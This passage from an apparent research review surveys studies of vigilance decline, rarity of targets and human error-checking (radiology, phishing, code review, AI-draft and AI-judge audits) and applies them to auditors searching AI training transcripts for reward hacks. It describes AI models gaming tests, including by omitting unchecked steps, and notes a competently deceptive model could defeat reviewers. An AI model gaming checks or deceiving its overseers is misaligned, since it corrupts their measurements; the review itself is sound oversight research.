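Breaks generally help, and there is evidence that they can be much shorter than Mackworth's half-hour rest. In a 1958 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Jenkins had people watch a clock like Mackworth's and press buttons when lights flashed. Without interruptions, they detected fewer clock signals and reacted to the lights more slowly as the session went on. With a 30-second interruption every five minutes, both changes were much smaller. McCormack found in the same year that an interruption after 40 minutes made people respond faster, and that a longer interruption helped more.

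It is clearer that breaks help than how much they help. In Mackworth's task, detection fell by about 10% in half an hour, so a break that fully restored it would gain back roughly that much. That is worth having, but it is small compared with the effect of rarity in the tool-search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites several later studies in which rest restored performance, sometimes only in part.

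Whether a change of task works as well as rest depends on what causes the decline. One theory is that watching uses up mental resources, so people need rest rather than another demanding task. Another is that monotony causes the decline, in which case variety should help. Ariga and Lleras proposed in 2011 that people lose track of the goal of a long task, and that briefly setting the task aside prevents this. They found that people could do better with a second task than with the main task alone. But in other experiments the decline was steeper when tasks became more demanding, and one study's finding that a moderate workload prevented the decline did not always replicate.

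Another hour of difficult code review may therefore not work as a break for an auditor. Switching between training environments would make the work less monotonous, but she would have to learn a new task each time. Nobody seems to have tested whether switching is worthwhile. Rewards may not help for long either, since adding them to a watching session improved performance only briefly.

People also do better when they control the pace, as in a 1993 experiment by Scerbo and colleagues cited in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Earlier work by Scerbo's group suggests one reason. People did worse when items came at irregular intervals than at regular ones, because they had to watch continuously and couldn't rest for a moment between items.

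Because pace matters, some researchers question how well the laboratory findings apply to ordinary work. Hancock argues that the decline in performance over time comes largely from forcing people to keep watching. However, studies of drivers in automated cars and of people doing surveillance work have found similar declines outside the classic laboratory tasks, though people doing those tasks also have little control over when something happens.

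### When auditors are likely to decline

An auditor who reads transcripts at her own speed has several advantages over Mackworth's observers. The text stays on the screen, and Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't fall over time when signals stay in place. She may spend minutes on each transcript, whereas Parasuraman and Davies found that people became worse at telling signals from other items when they had to judge at least 24 items a minute. She can also reread a passage if she notices that her mind has wandered.

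A quota could remove much of this protection by making the work much more like a fast vigilance task. If she has to finish 60 transcripts in a day, she may scroll through commands and test results so quickly that each is in view for only a second or two. She will also have less time to go back to the task description, and will judge more from memory.

Detection is also more likely to decline when the auditor reads for hours without a break, or when the outputs are very similar. This can happen even when targets are common. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, people watched a stream of images in which 10% to 20% were targets, and their detection rate still fell over time. Raising the share of hacks in a sample might therefore make auditors more willing to report them without keeping auditors alert through a long session.

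In a self-paced audit, the most likely change is that the auditor becomes more reluctant to report doubtful code as she learns how rare hacks are. Lapses of attention are also likely, but they would be easier to recognize because late in a session she would start to miss blatant hacks as well as subtle ones.

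## Studies of working inspectors

Most participants in the experiments described so far were volunteers, who lost nothing by missing a target. Radiologists who screen for breast cancer have far more at stake, and cancers are rarer in their work than targets are in almost any laboratory experiment. Screening programmes also keep good records, and many missed cancers are found later, so breast screening offers some of the best evidence on how people do this kind of job. This evidence suggests that rarity raises the miss rate at work too, but that long sessions do much less harm than the vigilance experiments imply.

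### Old mammograms in a hospital's queue

Over nine months, Evans and colleagues inserted 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal workflow of a hospital's breast screening service. An earlier reader had missed some of the cancers, although the lesions were visible to a radiologist who knew to look for them. Each case had a fictitious name and number and was read by one of 14 radiologists. The radiologists learned that a case was a test only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it, and none said that they had recognized one beforehand. The added cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%.

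Nine months after this phase ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours. They knew it was a study, and half of the cases showed cancer.

| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 30% | 12% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 27% |
| Discriminability (d′) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

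The last two rows follow from the first two under the equal-variance model. The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Radiologists in the clinic missed 15 cancers. In the laboratory, all six readers found seven of these, and at least one found each of the other eight. Most of the missed cancers were therefore visible to someone with the same training.

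The criterion was stricter in the clinic, as the theory predicts, but only by about 0.44. An ideal observer with a d′ of 1.4 would have raised it by about 3.3 if it weighed misses against false alarms the same way in both settings. The shift may have been small partly because screening radiologists look for anything suspicious enough to need more tests, which is much more common than cancer. *How one block of trials influences the next* puts cancer at roughly 0.5% of screening images and suspicious findings at roughly 5% to 10%. If this is the reason, auditors might miss fewer hacks if they were told to mark anything that deserves a second look, because they would report something often enough to stay in the habit.

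Discriminability was also lower in the clinic. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* takes this as a sign that rarity makes cancers harder to tell from healthy tissue, but the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues found no consistent effect of rarity on discriminability. The study by Evans and colleagues is too small to show which is right. With 50 cancers, a miss rate of 30% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 44%, and the false-alarm rate in the clinic is based on about ten mistakes.

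The study is also limited because it took place in one hospital and only six people read the cases at high prevalence. Those six had done 41% of the readings in the clinic, so the comparison is partly between different people, although the pattern was the same for those six alone. The significance test appears to count each reading as a separate observation, even though the same six people read the same cancers. The test cases may also have been harder than usual, since radiologists wrongly flagged 20% of the clean ones, about twice the rate in ordinary American screening.

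The most serious limit is that other conditions changed along with prevalence. In the laboratory, no patient's treatment depended on the answer, and the readers knew their work would be marked. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because people should try harder when they believe the patients are real. That is plausible, but a busy clinic has interruptions and other demands that a laboratory doesn't.

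Evans and colleagues could not remove this problem. If they had raised the share of cancers in the clinic to 50%, or even 10%, the radiologists would have noticed at once. A laboratory test with 50 cancers at the clinic's rate of 0.3% would have required nearly 17,000 mammograms. One person would need more than 300 hours to read them at 69 seconds each, the average in English screening.

### Radiologists who showed little or no effect

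Ten years earlier, a laboratory study by Gur, Rockette and colleagues had found no significant effect of prevalence on the performance of radiological readers. Its 14 readers looked for lung nodules, interstitial disease (which affects the tissue between the air sacs) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) at five levels of prevalence. The study measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one.

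The AUC depends only on how well readers rank the images, so it can't detect a change in criterion. A reader who becomes much more reluctant to report anything, while still ranking the images in the same order, will have the same AUC but miss more disease. The result is therefore evidence that discriminability held steady, as in most laboratory work, but the miss rate could still have changed.

Gur's team later went back to the readers' confidence ratings in *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*.

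| Abnormality | Prevalence | Average rating, normal images | Average rating, abnormal images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodule | 21% | 15.4 | 52.6 | 37.2 |
| Nodule | 2% | 20.1 | 57.6 | 37.5 |
| Interstitial disease | 28% | 17.4 | 34.8 | 17.4 |
| Interstitial disease | 3% | 21.1 | 38.8 | 17.7 |
| Pneumothorax | 21% | 4.7 | 59.8 | 55.1 |
| Pneumothorax | 2% | 6.0 | 61.7 | 55.7 |

When an abnormality was rarer, readers were more suspicious of both normal and abnormal images, and the difference in suspicion between them hardly changed. Evans and colleagues cite this as consistent with a criterion shift, which it is, but in the opposite direction from the one they found. A reader who reported every image above a fixed rating would have reported more images when the abnormality was rarer.

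This looks like the prevalence-induced concept change that Levari and colleagues found with coloured dots. But readers may instead rate each image against the others in the set, so a faint shadow stands out more when nearly every other image is normal. They may also give an image a slightly higher rating without being any more willing to call the patient back.

The studies also covered different ranges of prevalence. On the logarithmic scale used to set the best criterion, a fall from 21% to 2% is only a little over half as large as a fall from 50% to 1%. Gur's readers worked in a laboratory throughout, whereas the readers in the hospital study moved between a clinic and a laboratory, so the change of setting could explain some of the gap that Evans and colleagues found.

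In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), also from Gur's group, nine experienced radiologists re-read mammograms they had previously read at work, mixed with others that were new to them. On average they performed better in the clinic than in the laboratory, and their performance varied less there. If the same was true in the hospital study, that study may understate the effect of rarity, because its readers should have had an advantage in the clinic. But the way researchers choose old cases can favour the original reading, because a cancer the radiologist caught at the time is more likely to be on record than one nobody has found yet.

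Other experiments kept the images the same and changed only what radiologists expected. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search* (Reed, Ryan and colleagues), 22 experienced radiologists read 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, after hearing how many abnormal ones to expect. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* analysed the reading times from this experiment and a similar one. Radiologists spent an average of 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image when they expected 30% of the images to be abnormal, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected 73%. Telling an auditor that hacks are very rare may therefore make her read faster from the first output.

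Expecting problems to be common can also cause errors. *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016) found that radiologists raised more false alarms when they expected more disease, but only for some of the clinical contexts the researchers described to them.

*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) found no low-prevalence effect. Ten radiologists searched for three kinds of lesion, which appeared on between 2% and 40% of images, and their miss rate was higher for the most common kind. Radiologists may already know from practice how often each lesion occurs, and even four sessions of 500 trials may not change their expectations. Auditors would have much weaker prior knowledge, because the common hacks change from one training run to the next.

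### Starting the second reader at the other end

In the English breast screening programme, two people read each woman's mammograms separately. If they disagree about whether to recall her for more tests, a third reader or a group decides. Both readers usually work through the mammograms in the same order, in batches of a few dozen women. If attention fades during a batch, both readers will perform worst on the same women.

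Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested a simple remedy, having the second reader go through the batch backwards. The trial ran for a year at each of 46 screening centres and included 360 readers. Software randomly assigned each batch to be read in the same order or in opposite orders. In some same-order batches both readers went backwards, so a reader going backwards couldn't tell which group the batch was in.

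| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 596,642 | 597,505 |
| Cancers detected | 5,272 (0.88%) | 5,212 (0.87%) |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Earlier records from eight centres had suggested that opposite orders might find one more cancer in every 2,000 women, a gain of 0.05 percentage points. The trial's 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 points, so a gain that large is unlikely.

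The remedy could work only if readers found fewer cancers later in a batch, so the result suggests that any decline within a batch is small, but it doesn't rule one out. The median batch had 35 women, and *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the trial's protocol, gives the usual pace as about two women's mammograms a minute. A typical batch would then take less than 20 minutes, although readers often do several in a row. Only 16 of the 46 centres had systems designed to hide the first reader's decision from the second, and reading order would matter less if some second readers looked at that decision.

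Applied Radiology's *U.K. Study* reports that individual readers recalled fewer women over the course of a batch, up to 60 cases, with no change in the number of cancers they found. The researchers concluded that batches of up to 60 were likely beneficial.

The two readers in the trial disagreed about 3.4% of women, not far below the 4.1% whom the programme recalled. About one in five recalled women turned out to have cancer. An audit team with a similar disagreement rate would have to settle about 34 disagreements for every 1,000 outputs it read twice. The trial can't show how many cancers the second reader adds, because both groups had two readers.

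Two readers also miss some cancers. UK breast screening finds 8.6 cancers per 1,000 women, and another 2.9 per 1,000 are diagnosed before the next round. Some of these grew after the screening, and others were missed. Even if all were misses, the programme would be missing about a quarter of cancers. Checking the cases where readers disagree can't uncover a cancer that both readers passed, and the same would be true of a hack that looked clean to two auditors.

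### Two hundred mammograms without a break

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) used this trial's records to study long sessions. It followed readers over as many as 200 women since their last break, defined as at least 20 minutes without entering a decision. For most readers, 200 women meant more than two hours of work. The records also covered misses, because 2,046 of the women screened developed symptoms and were diagnosed with cancer within three years of screening.

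The readers spent an average of 74 seconds on the first woman's mammograms and 55 seconds on the 200th. They also recalled fewer women, 4.7% at the start and 3.2% by the end, so they raised fewer false alarms. Their hit rate showed no clear change. In signal detection terms, their criterion for recall became stricter and d′ did not fall.

A small decline in hits is still possible. The analysis estimated that every five extra women multiplied the odds of detection by 0.998, with a 95% interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. At the lower end of that interval, the odds would fall by about a fifth over 200 women, so a reader who began by catching 80% of cancers would end up catching about 76%. That drop would matter in a national programme, but it is much smaller than the 18-percentage-point gap that Evans and colleagues found between the clinic and the laboratory.

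These data are observational, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues checked the obvious alternative explanations. The women at the start of a batch might have differed from those at the end, but readers who read the batch in reverse order showed the same pattern. Faster readers might have chosen longer sessions, but the pattern held when the researchers compared sessions of similar length. The readers set their own pace and took breaks when they wanted, so the study could not test what happens when someone whose attention is slipping has to continue. The result may therefore not hold for auditors who have to meet a quota.

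Readers unexpectedly recalled more women just after a break. They recalled about 5% at first after a break of at least eight hours and about 4.7% after one of at least 20 minutes, and in both cases the rate then fell again. A break seems to loosen a reader's criterion for recall, and in this programme readers raised more false alarms as a result, without finding noticeably more cancers.

The readers became stricter without missing more cancers, probably because they began by recalling a great many women with only faint signs of cancer, nearly all of whom were healthy. They could stop recalling the women with the faintest signs and miss almost no cancers. Someone who already reports only the clearer cases has less room to tighten, and will miss more real targets with each further step.

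In Norway, the stricter criterion may have led radiologists to miss some cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues report an observational study of 610,104 women and 148 radiologists in the Norwegian programme. Over the first 100 cases in a sequence, false recalls fell by 10 per 1,000 women and correctly identified cancers fell by 0.2 per 1,000. That is 50 fewer false recalls for each cancer detection lost, which is worthwhile only if a miss is less than 50 times as bad as a false recall. The study left out cancers that the programme missed, so its data can't be used to calculate a hit rate. Radiologists may also have put difficult cases aside for later. Auditors' results would probably resemble Norway's more than England's, because a team that raises few false alarms has few borderline cases it could stop flagging.

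### Where the workplace and the laboratory disagree

The two kinds of evidence on time on task conflict mainly over hits. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline, and only four were done in real workplaces. One is the Norwegian study. In the oldest, wartime radar operators detected less after 30 to 45 minutes. In another, 16 radar operators showed no decline when researchers mixed simulated signals into live air traffic. In the last, airport screeners who could work for up to an hour and choose when to take a break detected simulated threats as well as colleagues who worked for 20 minutes.

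Experiments that imitate assembly-line inspection, baggage screening and driving have found that performance declines over time. But the participants knew that they were in a study and that no dangerous item would get through if they missed it. These experiments also tend to give people little control over the pace, which may matter more than the stakes. Wartime radar operators had to watch continuously, and their performance declined even though they had plenty of reason to pay attention.

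Performance can fall during a session when people read medical images in a laboratory. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* examined this fall in studies that used enriched sets, which contain a higher share of abnormal cases than clinics see. The vigilance decrement and the low-prevalence effect both predict a larger change over time when targets are rarer, so if either was responsible, performance should have fallen more in clinics than in the laboratory. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions*, the researchers also considered that readers might be adapting to the test set, in which case the fall would not carry over to clinical work. Later results from English screening fit the adaptation explanation better, since hits barely changed there.

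A team that tests its auditors on a long practice set with many hacks could therefore see a decline that would not occur in ordinary work, or that would have a different cause there.

The evidence on rarity conflicts less. Observers in the tool search by Wolfe and colleagues missed about four times as many targets at 1% prevalence as at 50%. For the radiologists that Evans and colleagues tested, the ratio was two and a half. Gur's results look like an exception largely because his team measured AUC rather than miss rates. But the rise in suspicion that his team later found does conflict with the other findings. Experts don't always become less willing to report a target when targets are rare, at least when giving ratings in a laboratory.

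All these radiologists had support that hack auditors usually lack. Readers in the English programme must examine at least 5,000 cases a year and take a yearly test on a set of known cases. Their centres also hold monthly reviews of the cancers that appeared between screening rounds. Readers learn about their misses from these reviews, which helps counter the habit of reporting too little.

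## Experiments on checking text, code and AI output

Unlike a radiologist looking for a suspicious shape, an auditor usually has to understand what a program does before she can call it a hack. Very few experiments on this kind of work have varied how common the targets are. One that did, on malicious emails, found that people did worse when attacks were rarer. Most of the others planted errors in AI output, or used questions the AI got wrong, and counted how many errors people caught. In those studies, 22% to 28% of the items had errors, and people missed more than half of them. The work is therefore hard even when errors are common, and rarity would presumably lead people to miss more.

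### Malicious emails at three rates

Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave people a simulated clerical job handling messages that contained sensitive personal information. Each participant dealt with 300 emails, of which 3, 15 or 60 (1%, 5% or 20%) were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer, the same pattern Mitroff and Biggs found in the Airport Scanner game.

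This is the best evidence that the low-prevalence effect extends to reading, but it is weaker than the evidence from pictures. Three rates are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and three attacks per person give a very coarse measure of individual performance. Attacks could also have succeeded more often either because people became stricter about what they called an attack or because they examined each email less closely. And some malicious emails are easy to spot from a strange sender address, without much understanding of the message.

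Sawyer and Hancock call their result a "prevalence paradox". When an automatic filter removes most attacks, the person checking what gets through becomes more likely to miss the ones that remain. The same should happen when a team improves its verifier, since the auditor will see fewer hacks among the accepted outputs.

A better filter is still worth having. Suppose 200 of 1,000 emails are attacks and people miss a quarter of them, so 50 get through. If the filter cuts the attacks to 10, at most 10 can get through, even if people miss every one. But the audit becomes less useful as a measurement, because it is more likely to miss a hack when few are left. The remaining hacks may also be harder to recognize than the ones the verifier now blocks, and experiments that use the same kinds of target at every rate don't capture that difference.

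In another email test, *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), participants passed 25.3% of phishing emails as legitimate and flagged 11.2% of legitimate ones as phishing. Their overall accuracy was 82.1%. Together, these figures imply that nearly half of the emails were phishing, so rarity cannot explain the missed attacks.

### Code review and the screening of abstracts

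Code review looks like the closest match to a hack audit, but the best-known figures on it come from SmartBear, a company that sells code review software. In 2006 it published an analysis of about 2,500 reviews done with its tool at Cisco. Reviewers logged fewer defects per line when they read large changes or read quickly. SmartBear advises reviewing no more than 400 lines at a time, at under 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes.

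The study calls for caution because of the company's commercial interest, and also because nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so it could not measure a miss rate. Data of this kind therefore can't establish the claim in SmartBear's guidance that a review within these limits should find 70% to 90% of the defects. Some reviews may have been fast partly because the reviewer found no defects and so had none to write up. Large changes may also contain fewer defects per line to begin with, for example when a programmer moves existing code from one file to another.

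Kemerer and Paulk (2009) estimated the share of defects that reviewers found, using records from a training programme in which programmers reviewed their own code and then logged the defects that later testing exposed. Reviewers who read 200 lines an hour or fewer found more than half of the defects, but even these careful readers, who knew the code well, missed a large share. Newly written code usually contains many mistakes, so this result is for common targets.

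These speeds are too slow for audits. A 3,000-line transcript would take six hours at 500 lines an hour and fifteen hours at 200. Much of a transcript is command output that an auditor can reasonably skim, but she has to decide which parts to skim before she knows where the hack is.

Researchers who write systematic reviews do a similar job when they screen thousands of abstracts for the few that are relevant. In a 2020 trial by Gartlehner and colleagues, 280 people made about 25,000 screening decisions on 2,000 abstracts. A single screener missed 13% of the relevant studies, and two screeners together missed 3%. The second screener therefore caught most of the studies that one missed, though if their misses had been independent, the two together would have missed only about 1.7%. The trial did not vary the proportion of relevant abstracts, so it gives no estimate of the effect of rarity.

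The effect of long sessions on this kind of work is even less certain. SmartBear's time limit comes from the same observational data as its other advice, and laboratory results on cognitive vigilance are inconsistent.

### Physicians checking AI drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Each physician saw 18 drafts, of which four (22%) contained errors. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed the errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one error was a misspelled medication name and another was outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two drafts failed to recognize a medical emergency. One patient had signs of a blood clot, and the other was a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, whose symptoms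 the draft attributed to a stomach bug.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, about two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each of the four errors was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Only five picked up a child's condition in one case.

For each of the four errors, at least a fifth of the physicians edited the draft but left the dangerous part unchanged. At least 65% missed each error, while only 35% to 45% sent the faulty draft without any edits. An audit team that took edits or comments as proof of careful reading would have counted those edited drafts as carefully reviewed.

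Biro and colleagues suggested that a vigilance decrement may have contributed, because most of the drafts were sound. Their experiment can't test this, since every physician saw the same share of faulty drafts and four errors in 18 messages are too few to trace a decline over a session. Trust in the AI is just as plausible an explanation, as 90% of the physicians said afterwards that they trusted its performance. The 22% error rate is also far above the rates at which the low-prevalence effect is strongest.

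In two of the errors, the draft left out something it should have said. Omissions matter for reward hacking because a model can also cheat by leaving out a step that the tests don't check. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, point out that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, between a quarter and a third of each. The paper tested eight versions of an AI judge that compared clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. Each version scored pairs of notes that differed by one error, and it ranked a pair correctly if it gave the flawed note the lower score. The judges ranked 79% to 94% of pairs correctly when the error was something added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where chance would give 50%.

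The human figures come from a different task and are based on only four errors, so Fox and colleagues call the comparison only indicative. If it holds, human readers are most useful where a developer already uses a model judge, because they would notice some of the omitted steps that the judge misses. The judges did better when Fox and colleagues had them list the facts in the transcript, then check the note for each one. An auditor could similarly list the task's requirements before reading the model's solution.

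### Experts checking an AI's marks

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI judge that marks teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's score and reasons for each quality, rated how far they agreed, and could change their own score. Dong and colleagues had altered 34 of the AI's 120 scores (28%) by at least two points. The participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores.

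Dong and colleagues dropped eight of the altered scores because the experts disagreed too much or the error could not be verified from the video. For the remaining 26, they counted an error as caught if the expert rated her agreement with the score at 1 or 2 out of 5. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the AI's correct scores.

| Planted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
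| Score altered by 2 points | 29% |
| Score altered by 3 points | 41% |
| Score altered by 4 points | 55% |
| AI too generous | 51% |
| AI too harsh | 40% |
| All planted errors | 44% |

The experts missed even the largest possible alteration, from one end of the scale to the other, almost half the time. They had already watched the video and given their own score, so they had more information than an auditor who reads a transcript once. An overgenerous score is more like a verifier accepting a hack, but there were only nine such scores.

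The 44% also depends on what counts as a catch. An expert who rated their agreement with a planted error at 3 out of 5 counts as having missed it. Without a cut-off, a planted error received less agreement than a correct score 77% of the time. Experts rarely changed their own scores, and only 17% of the changes they made on planted errors moved towards the false score. Dong and colleagues take the small number of changes as a sign that people can recognize a bad output without acting on it. But an expert who thought the AI was wrong had no reason to change their own score, so keeping it may have been the right decision. In an audit, a reader who has doubts but doesn't report them has missed the hack. Asking readers to rate their suspicion on a scale would record some doubts that a yes-or-no report would not.

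The "correct" scores are uncertain too. The experts agreed only moderately in their first ratings, and a single researcher who had seen the AI's comments decided the final answers. Dong and colleagues repeated the detection analysis with four other ways of determining the right answer, and the results hardly changed.

The narrator of one video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of the cell cycle. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct on their first viewing, though one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. The AI judge caught the error. A hack that exploits an obscure feature of a test framework could get past a whole team of auditors in the same way.

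### Evaluators who know the model is usually right

Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways people can check AI systems that know more than they do. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. In both experiments, the model answered 25% of the questions incorrectly.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions. The topics were contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, so few participants knew much about them. On their own they were right 55% of the time. They then questioned a language model for as long as they liked and could revise their answers, which raised their accuracy to 71%. Always accepting the model's answer would have scored 75%.

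Each of the 192 participants faced exactly one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation, so the participant deserves little credit. Recchia and colleagues found 40 cases in which people had caught the model contradicting itself or had pieced the answer together from its replies. They warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that was consistently wrong or competently deceptive.

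Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were more accurate than the others on questions the model got wrong, but Recchia and colleagues found no clear gain in accuracy overall. The gain on the model's wrong answers came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirming, but it appeared among people who mostly knew little about the topics. An auditor could similarly write down the best case that an output is a hack before deciding that it is clean.

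The second experiment gave people more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw the model's answer and explanation, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, which adds up to about 16 hours per person. Half of them also received a model-written list of things to look up. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, again no better than accepting every answer.

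Researching the model's answer made people more confident in it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues think participants became surer whenever they found support for any part of the explanation, even if the rest was false. Offering one batch of participants a $15 bonus per correct answer didn't prevent this. A model's explanation in a transcript could mislead an auditor in the same way. If it describes three changes to a program correctly and a fourth incorrectly, checking the first three could make her trust the whole explanation more.

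Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and their average accuracy was also 73%. Their scores varied much more, from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. Hiding the model's explanation from auditors might not raise the average hit rate, but it could help a few excellent auditors and make two auditors' mistakes less alike. With only ten people in the group, the result justifies little more than testing the idea.

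An earlier experiment had a more hopeful result, with people working with a model outperforming both the model and people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data, they found that on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. The researchers suspect that people did well partly by giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's when they didn't. This works only when people know things that the model doesn't. An auditor has that advantage when checking a function that returns 31 days for June, but much less of it when checking an attempt to speed up an unfamiliar compiler.

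Both experiments kept the model's error rate at 25% and gave everyone the same general description of its reliability, so they can't show how much people would check if errors were rarer or if people believed they were. Lijo's test on an AI reviewer varied the stated error rate and found a strong effect, but no experiment here did that with people.

### How well people told good from bad

The miss rates in these studies are hard to compare because the participants also differed in how readily they objected. Three of the studies provide enough data to calculate discriminability (d′) and the criterion (c) under the equal-variance model. The last column shows the criterion that would have given the fewest mistakes overall.

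| | Share of items with errors | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Best c if both mistakes are equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NEST-Phish*, emails | about 48% | 25% | 11% | 1.9 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Dong and colleagues, AI marks | 28% | 56% | 10% | 1.1 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | 25% | 63% | about 18% | 0.6 | 0.62 | 1.8 |

The first row's share of errors and the last row's false-alarm rate are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy figures. The calculation also pools everyone's answers, although people surely differed.

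The experts who checked the AI's marks missed more than half of the errors because correct and incorrect marks looked alike to them. They were not especially reluctant to object, and their criterion for objecting was close to optimal. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people objected too often, rejecting so many right answers that they were less accurate than the model they were checking. Either group would have caught more errors if encouraged to be more suspicious, but would also have raised many more false alarms.

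Low discriminability does more harm when targets are rare. Suppose hacks make up 1% of outputs, a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, and auditors always choose the best criterion. Auditors who could tell hacks from clean outputs as well as people told phishing from ordinary email would catch about 54% of the hacks. With the d′ of the experts who checked AI marks, they would catch about 20%, and with the d′ of the participants who questioned the model, about 1%. Nobody has measured these three catch rates, and they assume that d′ stays the same as targets become rarer, as it did on average in the laboratory studies.

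Auditors of training runs may well do better than the people in these experiments, because they usually know how to program and can run a suspicious function on new inputs instead of judging an explanation of it. An auditor who can only read the transcript has fewer advantages, and on a difficult task may be in much the same position as someone judging Lojban grammar for the first time.

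## Experiments that plant known targets

Several of the experiments on AI output planted errors so that researchers could count how many of them people caught. Planting can also change how people search. Planted hacks make hacks more common in what an auditor reads, so she may come to expect more of them. If someone tells her whether she caught a planted hack, she gets feedback that audits rarely provide. Planted hacks also give her something to find in a long run of clean transcripts, which may keep her alert. Most experiments change at least two of these conditions at once, but a few recent ones have begun to separate them.

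### Bursts of frequent targets

*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a 2007 experiment in which Wolfe's group interrupted a search for rare targets with short periods in which targets were common. People searched X-ray images of luggage, starting with 300 training bags, half of which contained a target. They then searched 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target, without learning whether they were right. The researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 bags among these. In each burst, half the bags contained a target and people received feedback.

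With the bursts in place, people missed no more targets at 2% prevalence than at 50%. But they raised more false alarms and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had loosened the criterion without making people better at telling weapons from harmless objects. The bursts also took a lot of extra work, since the researchers planted 200 targets to help people find 20.

Caruso and colleagues suggest that the bursts worked because people received feedback only during them, and so probably used them to judge how common targets were in the whole task. An auditor who gets feedback only on seeded hacks might similarly overestimate the real hack rate and therefore report more doubtful cases.

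It isn't clear how long the effect lasts. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites experiments in which the effect wore off within a few dozen displays. The luggage experiment had about 100 ordinary bags for every burst, and performance held up, perhaps because another burst always came soon.

Two later studies got better results with professionals. One tested cytologists, who examine cervical smears for signs of cancer, and the other tested newly trained airport officers. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that a burst of frequent targets made both groups more willing to report a target, during the burst and afterwards, and that d′ rose too. In the airport study, described in Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, officers searched five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs. Only the fourth set contained many weapons.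 The officers did better on that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where weapons were rare again.

The officers were new to the job, so practice on the first four sets may explain some of the gain in the fifth. Another explanation for the rise in d′, from *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, is that bursts can restore discriminability only in tasks where rarity had lowered it. The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues found no consistent effect of rarity on d′, so a team shouldn't count on bursts to raise d′ when auditing for hacks.

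### Expecting more targets, or learning from feedback

A burst changes both how common targets are and how much feedback people get. Becker's group separated the two in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026). Their first experiment tested whether planted targets have to come in bursts. In it, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T, without feedback. The students also did a version with 50 extra displays. For about half of the students, the extra displays came as a burst in the middle, and 25 of them contained a T. For the others, the extra displays were scattered through the task, and all 50 contained a T. After each extra display, the students saw whether there had been a T and where it was.

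Students found more of the ordinary targets with either kind of planting, and neither kind was clearly better. Scattered targets would be easier to use in an audit, because the auditor wouldn't have to stop her real work for a burst.

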